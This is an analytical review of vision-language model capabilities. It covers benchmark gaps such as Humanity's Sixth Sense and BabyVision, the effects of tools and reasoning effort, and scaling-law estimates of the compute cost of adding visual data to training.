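The models may still have used the picture on some of these questions, because a blurred dog is still recognisable as a dog. On POPE, a benchmark about which objects are present, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 89.5% of the fifth of questions least sensitive to blurring and all of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, another benchmark, it made more errors on the most sensitive questions. Zhang's best evidence is a handful of questions that three models all got wrong with over 99% confidence, and on which blurring made practically no difference.

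Irrelevant text can also make a model misread a picture. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, asked seven open models questions they could answer only from the picture, such as what colour a flag in a painting was. Adding a caption that didn't contain the answer turned 3.4–13.6% of the correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. The effect was larger for charts and X-rays than for photographs.

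Irrelevant pictures can also distract models from text. On a harder set of questions, they made the models abandon 0.7–8.8% of their correct answers from text, and most of the models were more easily distracted from text by pictures than from pictures by text. The better a model could answer from the relevant source alone, the less the other source distracted it (a correlation of −0.90). Reliance on text may therefore result partly from weak vision, in which case it should decline as models get better at reading pictures.

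Some scores that look like visual skill come from models giving the same answer every time. BedBench tested three models without the images, and all three always answered "3" when asked how many floors of an object were visible. That answer was right 43% of the time.

### Which causes would more data cure?

More pictures with ordinary captions should help most with recognition. A model can learn to name a rare moth from a captioned picture, though it could learn where the moth lives from text. Such pictures seem much less useful for learning about position, number, negation and time. Kamath and colleagues estimated, from how CLIP-style models improved with more parameters and data, that reaching human performance on these skills would take an impractical amount of either. Captions translated from other languages didn't help, because people leave out the same things in every language.

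Changing the instructions given to caption writers did increase mentions of number and position. For pictures from the same source, the instructions for LLaVA's and Molmo's data produced two to three times as many of these mentions as COCO's. The pictures already contained this information, but the captions often left it out, so a developer may improve these skills more by describing existing pictures better than by collecting new ones. Another option is to train the model to predict the image as well as the text, so that details no caption mentions can still affect the loss.

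Larger models solve some of these problems but not others. Between the 0.8-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, scores on six of BedBench's thirteen tasks rose by 18 to 42 points. One of the six was counting how many different colours there were, but scores for exact counts of each colour stayed close to zero. Training on just 800 examples with exact counts raised those scores, at least for objects of the same kind.

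Fixing the losses from shrinking and patching requires more visual tokens per picture or a better encoder, and extra training data alone won't be enough. Fixing the delay inside the language model may also require a design change. Native multimodal pretraining may not be enough, since Nikankin and colleagues found separate circuits for images and text even in Gemma 3, whose language model learned from both together. Neither they nor Shanbhag and colleagues retrained a model to use the picture earlier, so it remains unclear how much that would help.

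## Is the gap closing, and what closes it?

The gap is closing faster on some tests than on others. On BabyVision, a set of basic visual puzzles, the best score rose from 49.7% in January 2026 to 90.5% in July. That is close to the adults' 94.1%, although the newer models could use Python to analyse the image. Claude Fable 5, the model that scored 90.5%, scored only 34.5% on Humanity's Sixth Sense without tools. Scores on that test are rising too, mostly from one model version to the next. Image tools can add up to 20 points, while longer reasoning adds less. Targeted training brings large gains on the skills it covers and smaller gains on others.

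### When models first matched people

In 2021, models passed the human baselines of a leading text test and a leading visual test. In January, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks from 2019, against a human baseline of 89.8. Later that year, Alibaba's AliceMind scored 81.3% on the second version of the visual question answering (VQA) dataset, against 80.8% for people.

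The VQA result meant less than it seemed to, because exact matching lowered the human score and models could gain points by guessing. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that this guessing led other researchers to release a balanced version of VQA in 2017, which made it harder to score well by giving common answers. A 2018 study found that models still relied heavily on patterns in the answers and did badly when the usual answers changed between training and testing.

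Researchers then built two kinds of harder tests. Some, like MMMU, require expert knowledge, and the best models now do well on them. Others went back to basic perception. BLINK, for example, is a set of classical vision problems on which people score 95.7%, according to Chen and colleagues. The models of 2024 scored far lower.

New tests keep replacing the ones models have mastered, so the best-known gap at any time comes from a recent test on which models do badly. To measure progress, we have to compare successive models on the same test.

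### Newer models on the same tests

The newest BabyVision scores come from Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the model's launch date as 16 July 2026. The table compares these scores with Guo and colleagues' results for the same models on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

| | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools |
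|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 23.5% |

In January, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% on BabyVision and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, so both companies' models gained more than 50 points in about half a year. The four models rank in the same order on both tests, but models with near-human scores on the puzzles had scores of a third or less on everyday scenes.

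Python probably accounts for a good part of the BabyVision gain. A model with Python can enlarge part of a picture, count regions of one colour or trace a line pixel by pixel, which helps with mazes and tangled lines. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, the model card lists Claude Fable 5 at 23% and 46%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 17% and 35%, apparently without and with tools. A question counts as solved if at least one of five attempts is right. On MMMU-Pro, the five models with scores gain only 2 to 5 points. Developers may also have trained on puzzles like those in BabyVision after it was published, but we can't tell from the scores how much this helped.

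Humanity's Sixth Sense gives a cleaner comparison, because the same researchers tested all the versions without tools.

| Model line | Scores, oldest version to newest |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% |
| GPT Sol 5.6, 6, 6.1 | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 1.3 | 24.5%, 37.4% |
| GPT Luna 5.6, 6 | 21.6%, 21.0% |

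Each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points either way, so the small changes, such as those between the first two versions of Sol and of Flash, could be chance, but the large ones can't be. The large changes also came quickly. When Moonshot AI launched a model in July, it still compared it with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the successors to both were out in time for a paper in October. That paper's 25 models don't include Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so its best score of 53.6% is probably already out of date.

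### How far is it to the human score?

Percentage points are a poor unit for extrapolation, because a model can't keep gaining 20 points per version once it is near 100%. A common alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 88% has about 2. Equal steps in log-odds therefore become smaller steps in percentage points as scores approach 100%.

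1. Opus 4.8, with 23.5%, has log-odds of −1.18, and Opus 5.5, with 44.6%, has −0.22. The gain is 0.96.
2. The human score of 93.1% has log-odds of 2.60, so Opus 5.5 needs another 2.82.
3. Dividing 2.82 by 0.96 gives 2.9, or about three more gains of the same size. These would take the score to roughly 68%, then 85%, then 94%.

If each gain took six months, the Opus line would match people in about a year and a half.

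The estimate is quite different for other model lines. Sol gained 0.71 from 5.6 to 6.1 and would need almost four more gains of that size. Gemini Flash gained only 0.39 across four versions and would need between seven and eight. Given the published margins for sampling error, the Opus gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.2, so Opus would need between two and four more gains instead of three.

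The method also assumes that models will improve on the remaining questions at the same rate as on the earlier ones. The remaining questions may require skills, such as judging depth from a flat picture, that models can't learn without a new method. Some of the answer keys are probably wrong or debatable, which would slow gains near the top even for a model that saw perfectly. Progress could also be faster than the method predicts, because developers now know about the test and can work on the weaknesses it exposes, as they may have done with BabyVision. Version numbers don't measure time or effort, so the extrapolation is better evidence that parity could come within a few model generations than that it will come by any particular date.

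### Is vision improving more slowly than text?

Scores in mathematics have risen faster. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The log-odds rose by 6.6 in 14 months, or almost 0.5 per month. If the Opus gain on Humanity's Sixth Sense took six months, it was 0.16 per month, about a third of that pace.

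But progress on FrontierMath has been unusually fast, and it is an odd comparison for easy visual questions. On SimpleBench, the text test that people find fairly easy, the best score rose from 41.7% for o1-preview in September 2024 to 86.6% two years later. In log-odds, this is a gain of 2.2, or about 0.09 per month, so models may be improving faster on easy visual questions than they did on easy text questions. BabyVision's gain of 0.3 to 0.4 per month is close to FrontierMath's if we ignore the switch to Python.

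Unusually slow progress in vision therefore doesn't seem to explain why the visual gap on everyday scenes persists. Models were already strong at text when these tests appeared, and Humanity's Sixth Sense is only a few months old. Mathematics also has an advantage that could last, because a computer can check many mathematical answers. That makes it easy to produce training problems with reliable solutions, whereas a person has to look at a photograph to check an answer about, for example, who will be served next.

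### A stronger language model

One way to improve a vision-language model is to replace only its language model with a better one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* with 34 language models from seven families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each in the same way on the same images and text, starting with the same SigLIP vision encoder. The paper describes the encoder as fixed, but its table of settings lists the whole model as trainable in the second stage, so the encoder may have adapted somewhat.

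Parameter count turned out to be a poor guide across families. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B are about the same size, but their training losses on images and text followed different curves. Li and colleagues therefore condensed the scores on 40 text benchmarks into a single number, *S*, for each language model's ability, and fitted this formula for the average accuracy on 35 visual benchmarks:

accuracy = *A*·*S* + (*B*₀ − *B*ₘ·*S*)·ln *D* + *P*₀

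*D* is the amount of image-and-text training data in billions of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is what the model gains from its language ability, and the second is what it gains from visual training. They fitted the formula mostly to small models and then predicted the starting accuracy of two 72-billion-parameter models. The predictions were off by 1.9 and 0.7 points.

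The choice of language model matters a lot in this formula. Among language models with up to 8 billion parameters, *S* ranged from −0.37 to 0.34. With 50 billion tokens of training data, the fitted formula predicts a score roughly 13 to 15 points higher for the strongest of these models than for the weakest, while ten times more data adds only about 3.5 points. The formula also implies that stronger language models gain less from additional data, but the evidence for this is thin, since leaving the effect out raised the average error for the 72-billion-parameter base model only from 2.1 to 2.4 points.

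This doesn't mean that a better language model makes the system see better, because the 35 benchmarks include MMMU and others that models can partly answer without the picture, and the averages aren't corrected for guessing. A separate comparison of 17 published models in the same paper suggests that the benefit of a better language model is also limited. A model whose language part scored 10 points higher on text scored only 2.3 points higher on visual benchmarks. If that trend held, even a perfect text score would correspond to a visual score of about 82%.

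Tests that depend more on the picture give mixed results. Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions from pictures alone, so that the wording revealed as little as possible. Qwen3.5-9B got 42.0% of these right, while the 397-billion-parameter version got 38.4%. The share of exactly correct counts on BedBench also stayed near zero in the larger versions of Qwen3.5.

On Humanity's Sixth Sense, expensive models usually beat cheaper ones from the same company. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, GPT-6 Sol 31.2% and GPT-6 Luna 21.0%. OpenAI's models may differ in much more than size, though, and the largest models with known sizes did poorly. Kimi K3 scored 25.5% with 2.8 trillion parameters, but its vision encoder has only 401 million, about 1/7,000 of the total. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and was second on the Vision Arena leaderboard when it launched on 3 August (Alibaba, 2026).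 It scored 33.0%, only about 2 points more than the cheaper Qwen3.8-flash.

### Longer reasoning and more video frames

Guo and colleagues ran three models at every available level of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. GPT-6 Astra gained about 11 points from the lowest level to the highest, Claude Opus 5.5 about 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3. These are averages of the gains in the benchmark's four domains, weighted by number of tasks.

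More effort didn't help everywhere. At both the lowest and highest effort settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 22% of the questions about what someone could reach. On questions about what had happened before the picture was taken, its score fell from 64% to 50% when the effort rose from "high" to "xhigh". That drop is seven tasks, with one attempt at each, so some of it may be chance. But if the models mainly needed longer reasoning, the highest setting should usually be the best, and it was in only five of twelve combinations of model and domain.

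Longer reasoning can't explain the progress between versions either. Opus 5.5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 but used an average of 1,496 thinking tokens per task, down from 2,416. Part of that drop came from running Opus 5.5 at a lower effort setting. Sol also improved from version 5.6 to 6.1, while its thinking tokens per task fell from 3,630 to 2,298. Gemini 3.8 Flash used more than five times as many thinking tokens as Gemini 3.7 Flash and scored less than 2 points higher. The Opus and Sol gains must come from changes to the models themselves, such as their training data, size or vision encoder, but we can't tell which from the scores.

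Showing the model more frames also helps on video. GPT-6 Astra solved 33.8% of the video tasks with at most 10 frames per clip, 45.3% with 100 and 51.7% with 500, which was still 40 points below people. Three other models gained 6 to 9 points from 10 to 500 frames, about as much as the margin of error on each score.

### Letting models work on the image

Image tools helped more than extra reasoning did, at least for Anthropic's models. Guo and colleagues gave four models a coding environment to crop and enlarge pictures, extract video frames and measure distances. The models worked on 388 of the 522 tasks.

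| Model and environment | Single answer | With tools | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 14 |

Opus 5 gained more from tools than from the upgrade to Opus 5.5. The OpenAI models gained less, but they also did less with the tools. Codex used at most about twice as many thinking tokens as a single answer, while Claude Code used 12 to 14 times as many. No model ran in both environments, so the difference could come from the models or the environments.

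One video question is which team probably won a rugby game. Opus 5 chose the wrong team in all three single answers because it assumed that a kneeling player in white had lost. With tools, it extracted frames from the seconds after the final whistle, enlarged a small group of players, and chose the team in white because its players were raising their arms. That cue was in the original video, but it was small and brief.

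Closer inspection doesn't help when the difficulty is depth, because enlarging a flat picture adds detail but not depth. Across the four models, tools reduced failures from 944 to 759, and most types of perception error fell by about a fifth. The exception was mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space, which fell only from 102 cases to 101.

Tools can make this mistake worse. In one task, a light bulb hangs above a man, and the model has to say where the bulb would land if it fell. Without tools, Opus 5 correctly answered that it would land behind him in all three attempts. With tools, it measured the bulb's position in pixels, drew a vertical line down the image and concluded that the bulb would land on his head. It based its answer on the line even though its reasoning included the possibility that the bulb might hang half a metre behind him. Overall, tools turned 112 of Opus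 5's wrong answers into right ones and 30 right answers into wrong ones, though some of these would have changed on a second attempt without tools.

Models' ability to read scientific images is easier to measure. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests it with 161 tasks, on which models can use code and image tools. A model scores on a task only if it gets it right in three separate runs, which is much stricter than pass@3. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 61%. These scores aren't comparable with those on Humanity's Sixth Sense, because VIALS-AA requires specialist knowledge and uses a different scoring rule.

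Using tools more didn't reliably produce better answers here. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to Sol's 59%. In one task, the models had to estimate a protein's molecular weight from the height of a faint spot in a gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the right range after six turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 versions of the image, but it seems to have measured the printed number next to the spot instead of the spot itself, an error that more measuring couldn't fix.

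Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra would score about the same on pass@3, since each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once. Their strict scores differ more because Kimi solved 45% of the tasks in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. Much of the difference between a good model and the best one on this test is therefore how consistently they solve the tasks.

### Training for the skill itself

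Singla and colleagues tried to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to rely more on the image. They took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. They then trained a separate version of the model for each kind of question, keeping the vision encoder fixed. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the answers that score above the average for that question more likely. The table shows results on 100 images held out of training.

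| How Gemini wrote the questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| By rewriting the benchmark's own question | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| From sub-questions about the image, made all at once | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| From the original question and sub-questions made in a chat | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| From the image alone | 21.5% | 39.3% |

On about 200 questions from other sources, the original model scored 40.9%, the version trained on rewritten questions scored 58.4%, and the other three trained versions scored between 48.6% and 52.6%. So training on 440 images improved answers about other kinds of images, which most of the repairs for printed text did not do.

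Part of the gain may have little to do with vision. The training also rewarded answers in the right format, and a model that states its answer clearly loses fewer points in automated grading. Singla and colleagues acknowledge this for the first test and treat the second as cleaner evidence, but a habit of formatting answers properly would carry over to new questions. To separate the two effects, they would have to train another version on format alone, or check how much the trained models' scores fall without the picture. Each score is also based on only 100 questions, which gives it a margin of error of almost 10 points either way.

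In a related experiment in the same paper, which involved no training, the researchers gave eleven models a simpler question about the same image and its correct answer before asking the harder one. The most suitable kind of simpler question raised average accuracy by 8 to 18.5 points. Singla and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to combine the visual evidence. But the correct answers also gave the models details of the image that they might not have been able to see, so the gain doesn't show how much they could have worked out for themselves.

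Training of this kind depends on correct answers, which are expensive to get for pictures. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions and answers from the image alone, human reviewers had to correct 43% of the answers, compared with between 12% and 22% for the other three kinds of question. Without human checks, a developer using such model-written data would be training on many mistakes, especially in the questions that depend least on existing text.

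## What does it cost to add visual data to training?

The most direct estimate is that adding 0.1 to 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token means a model needs 5% to 17% more compute to predict text as well as it would without them. Another set of experiments implies a much larger increase, about 20% to 65%. Researchers also disagree about how fast the amount of visual data should grow as models get larger, partly because some measure how well a model predicts images and others measure how well it predicts the text next to them. The largest of these training runs used roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train a recent flagship model.

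### Finding the best split between model size and data

At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the compute for a training run is

*C* = 6*ND*.

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two go into making the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the model. With a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a developer can train a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, one with 2 billion on 50 billion tokens, or one with half a billion on 200 billion tokens.

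A model that is too small can't absorb all the data, and one that is too large sees too little of it. Researchers look for the best size in between with an IsoFLOP experiment, which compares training runs of equal compute:

1. They fix a budget and train models of several sizes, each on the number of tokens that uses up the budget.
2. They plot each model's loss against the logarithm of its size. The points form a U, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola gives the best *N*. The best *D* is then *C*/(6*N*).
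3. They repeat this for several budgets.
4. They plot the logarithm of the best *N* against the logarithm of *C*. The slope of the line through these points is the exponent *a*, and the same plot for *D* gives *b*.

The result is a pair of rules, in which ∝ means "grows in proportion to":

*N* ∝ *C*^*a* and *D* ∝ *C*^*b*, with *a* + *b* = 1.

The exponents add up to 1 because *N* times *D* has to grow in proportion to *C*. If both are 0.5, a budget 100 times larger means making both the model and the dataset 10 times larger. For text models, the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data.

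The scaling law for the lowest loss at each budget can be written as

*L*(*C*) = *A*·*C*^(−*α*) + *E*.

*E* is the floor, *A* sets the size of the loss above it, and *α* determines how quickly that part shrinks.

The exponents depend on the method used to estimate them. Besides using IsoFLOP, researchers can pool the loss curves of all their runs and pick the model with the lowest loss at each budget. For the same runs, *More Than Seeing* (2026) reports a model exponent for text of about 0.65 with IsoFLOP and 0.58 with pooled curves. So a difference of a few hundredths between two studies means little, though comparisons within one study are more reliable.

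### The first laws for mixed data

Research on scaling laws for mixed data began with *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), which covered more than 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters and seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code. Its formula combines a separate scaling law for each kind of data with a term for how two kinds interact. That term includes a constant benefit and a competition penalty that depends on model size and the amount of data, so two kinds of data that compete in small models can help each other in larger ones.

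*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) trained 457 models from scratch on captioned images, illustrated documents and plain text. The models used 0.3 to 4 billion parameters for each token, and they took images as input but predicted only text. For models without a vision encoder, the best split of compute between model size and data was almost the same as for text models. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.53, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.47.

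Shukor and colleagues also compared four data mixtures. The model exponent ranged from 0.518 to 0.582 and was lower in the two mixtures with the most captioned images. They suggest that longer training helps more than a larger model when image tokens are common. But when they refitted the law to random resamples of their runs, the exponent's standard deviation was 0.088, larger than the whole range across the mixtures, so the comparison is weak evidence that visual data changes the best split.

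### Does vision need more data than language?

Tong and colleagues provide stronger evidence, using models that learned to predict both text and images. They ran the IsoFLOP analysis separately for text loss on held-out web pages and for visual loss, which is the error in removing noise from the features of held-out images.

For dense models, which use nearly all their parameters for every token, the exponents for model size and data were 0.47 and 0.53 for language, compared with 0.37 and 0.63 for vision. With 100 times more compute, the best language model would be 8.7 times larger and trained on 11.5 times more data, while the best vision model would be 5.5 times larger and trained on 18 times more data.

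Tong and colleagues conclude that vision's need for data, relative to language's, grows as *N*^0.57. The steps are:

1. If *N* ∝ *C*^*a*, then *C* ∝ *N*^(1/*a*), and therefore *D* ∝ *N*^(*b*/*a*).
2. For language, *b*/*a* is 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. For vision, it is 0.63/0.37, or 1.70.
3. The ratio of visual data to language data therefore grows as *N*^(1.70 − 1.13) = *N*^0.57.
4. From 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the ratio grows by a factor of 100^0.57, or about 14. From 1 billion to a trillion, it grows by 1,000^0.57, or about 51.

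The factor of 51 multiplies whatever ratio of visual to text tokens was best at 1 billion parameters, so it doesn't mean that a trillion-parameter model needs 51 visual tokens for every text token.

The factor is also very sensitive to the fitted exponents. If the model exponent for vision were 0.40 instead of 0.37, the ratio would grow 13-fold by a trillion parameters. If it were 0.34, the ratio would grow about 275-fold. The two fitting methods in *More Than Seeing* differed by twice that much, so the direction of Tong and colleagues' result is more credible than the factor of 51.

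They argue that, because of this difference, no single model size is best for both kinds of data, so a developer must either train too little on vision or waste compute by training too much on language. But more training on vision requires more training on language only if the mixture is fixed. A developer can add images without adding text, and then the only extra compute is for those images.

### Mixture-of-experts models

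In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them per token, though all of them still have to fit in memory.

Tong and colleagues repeated their analysis with models that had 16 times as many experts as they used per token. The exponents for parameters and data were 0.41 and 0.59 for language, and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision. The gap between the two data exponents fell from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same derivation as before, vision's need for data relative to language grows as about *N*^0.34, where *N* counts only active parameters. It grows by a factor of 5 from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters and by a factor of 10 from 1 billion to 1 trillion, compared with 14 and 51 in the earlier analysis.

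But the difference shrinks mainly because language now needs more data, not because vision needs less. With 100 times more compute, the optimal amount of text grows by a factor of 15 instead of 11.5, which is a drawback for a developer who is running out of text. The benefit is that the model predicts text better for the same compute. At 10²¹ operations, the multimodal models had a text perplexity of 12.3 with experts and 13.3 without.

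In one model with 256 experts per layer, the router used far more experts mainly for text than mainly for images, although training encouraged an even distribution. This fits the scaling exponents, since language gains more than vision from additional parameters.

Other groups found that experts save data or compute. In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the same loss on image captions with a tenth of the data when visual and text tokens had separate experts. Shukor and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones with the same number of active parameters, but the advantage shrank as the dense models got larger. Their models also worked better when a router learned where to send each token than when the division between images and text was fixed.

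### The price of keeping text performance

Wu and colleagues measured more directly how much compute a model trained on mixed data needs to match the text loss of a text-only model. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion text tokens and added 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token. If the model size and the amount of text stay the same, the added tokens raise total compute by 10%, 20% or 30%, but matching the text loss may not require that much extra compute.

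To find out, they fitted one family of curves to the lowest text losses:

*L* = *E* + (*K*ᵣ / *C*ₜ)^*β*.

*C*ₜ is the compute spent on text tokens, and *r* is the number of multimodal tokens per text token. The floor *E* and the exponent *β* are the same for all mixtures, and only the constant *K*ᵣ differs. The extra cost follows in three steps:

1. Take the text loss that a text-only model reaches with compute *C*₀.
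2. A mixture reaches the same loss when *K*ᵣ/*C*ₜ equals *K*₀/*C*₀. It therefore needs text compute of Γ*C*₀, where Γ = *K*ᵣ/*K*₀.
3. The multimodal tokens add *r* times as much compute again, so the total is (1 + *r*)Γ*C*₀.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Γ | (1 + *r*)Γ | Extra compute to match the text loss | Extra compute if size and text stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.047 | 4.7% | 10% |
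| 0.2 | 0.915 | 1.098 | 9.8% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 1.169 | 16.9% | 30% |

Γ is below 1, so the mixed models needed less text compute than the text-only model to reach the same text loss. At *r* = 0.3, they saved 10% of *C*₀ on text and used 27% of *C*₀ on multimodal tokens. By this measure, each unit of multimodal compute replaced 0.37 units of text compute, compared with about 0.50 units at *r* = 0.1.

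The saving may come from the extra text in Wu and colleagues' multimodal data, which includes captions and illustrated documents, rather than from the pictures. *More Than Seeing* compared training with images to training with the visual content removed, using the same mixture and compute. Text losses differed by at most 0.13%, and by almost nothing on average. If the same is true of Wu and colleagues' models, the words around the pictures produced the saving.

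The percentages also depend on small differences in loss. In *More Than Seeing*, the exponent *β* was about 0.2, so a Γ of 0.90 corresponds to a difference of only 2% in the loss above the floor. A little noise could therefore shift the percentages by several points. The figures are also for the best model size at each budget, and Wu and colleagues caution that a model of fixed size may not recover its text loss with the same extra compute.

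### A higher estimate

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) fits a scaling law to 268 training runs on text, images and audio, using mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters. In its formula, other kinds of data can reduce both the effective amount of text and the effective size of the model.

For a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion visual tokens, they calculate that the visual tokens cancel the effect of about 51 billion text tokens. Their coefficients also imply that the model's effective size for text falls by about 4%. To make up for both losses, a developer would need a model about 4% larger and about 5% more data. Including the visual tokens themselves, training would take 21% more compute than text-only training. The same calculation gives 42% more compute for 0.2 visual tokens per text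 token and 64% more for 0.3, about four times Wu and colleagues' figures.

One likely reason is that Khandelwal and colleagues' models also had to predict image tokens, while Wu and colleagues counted only the loss on text. Predicting images may take up capacity the model could otherwise use for language. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that text data helped their models predict captions from images but made them worse at predicting images from captions.

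Image prediction can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tong and colleagues' models also predicted images and lost little text performance. At 10²¹ operations, their dense multimodal model had a text perplexity of 13.3, against 13.6 for a text-only model. Their mixture-of-experts model had 12.3, against 12.0 for text only. The studies also used different data, tokens and numbers of experts, so nobody can yet say which of the two estimates would hold for a new model.

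### Why the exponents disagree

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) provides another set of exponents, from matched series of mixture-of-experts models trained with and without a pretrained vision encoder. The table compares the model exponent *a* across the studies. A lower exponent means that more of the additional compute should go into data.

| Study | What the visual loss measures | *a* for text | *a* for visual loss | Difference |
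|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | error in predicting image features | 0.47 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Tong and colleagues, with experts | error in predicting image features | 0.41 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | error in predicting image tokens and captions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | error in predicting captions | 0.525 | 0.520 | −0.005 |
| Wu and colleagues | error in predicting text that accompanies images | about 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.69 | −0.03 to +0.04 |
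| Chen and colleagues, with encoder | error in predicting text that accompanies images | 0.42 | 0.46 | +0.04 |
| Chen and colleagues, without encoder | error in predicting text that accompanies images | 0.43 | 0.57 | +0.14 |

Only Tong and colleagues found that vision clearly needs more data than language. Their loss covers the image itself, while in three of the other studies the visual loss is an error in predicting text, which a model can often do without the picture. That loss should therefore behave much like ordinary text loss, and it is a poor measure of how much visual data a model needs to see well.

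Khandelwal and colleagues' result complicates this explanation, because their models also predicted images and the best split was still even. They converted each image into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and their visual loss also included captions. The greater need for data may therefore come from how Tong and colleagues represented and predicted images, rather than from images in general.

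The model exponent also depends on the vision encoder. It rose from 0.46 to 0.57 when Chen and colleagues removed the encoder, presumably because the language model then has to learn to process raw images and needs more parameters. Tong and colleagues used a pretrained encoder and Wu and colleagues didn't. An effect of this size would explain roughly a third of the difference between their visual exponents for mixture-of-experts models. But their text exponents, 0.41 and 0.65, differ almost as much, and a vision encoder should hardly affect those. Much of the disagreement must come from how the two groups trained their models and fitted the curves, so the last column of the table is the fairest comparison.

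### Starting from a trained language model

Developers can avoid much of the cost by adding images to an existing language model. Tian and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch needed more than ten times as much captioned-image data to reach the same loss as one that started from a trained language model. This comparison doesn't count the text used to train the language model, so it shows a saving only for developers who already have one.

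The advantage also fades with more training. Shukor and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with ones that started from a language model trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but the researchers estimate that catching up on illustrated documents and plain text may take up to a trillion.

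Adding images late can damage what the model has learned from text. Khandelwal and colleagues took a model trained on 100 billion text tokens and trained it on another 50 billion tokens of mixed data. When only 10 billion of these were text, the text loss jumped and hadn't settled by the end of the run. Their formula for predicting text loss was much more accurate when 40 billion were text.

The vision encoder may also have to grow with the language model. Tian and colleagues combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion. Enlarging the encoder beyond a certain size hardly reduced the loss, but that size increased with the size of the language model. By this pattern, the encoder in Kimi K3, with about 1/7,000 of the model's parameters, looks very small, though nobody has tested the pattern near that scale.

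Chen and colleagues' results point the other way, towards having no encoder. Their models without an encoder were less efficient in every test but improved faster with compute. The fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, well within a large developer's compute budget. They cross first for science and mathematics questions with simple diagrams, and much later for captions, screenshots and reading text in images. An encoder is therefore likely to remain useful longest for the tasks that depend most on seeing.

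### What a token count leaves out

If vision does need much more data, repeating the same images will help only for a while. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over the same visual data is worth 63% of a pass over new data, a third pass 23% and a fifth only 3%. However many repeats there are, together they would be worth no more than one extra pass over new data. Their models did no better with 5 billion visual tokens shown five times than with about 15 billion different tokens shown once. Earlier work on text found little loss from up to four passes over the same data. Mixture-of-experts models may be especially prone to memorising repeated data, so dense models might benefit more from repeated images.

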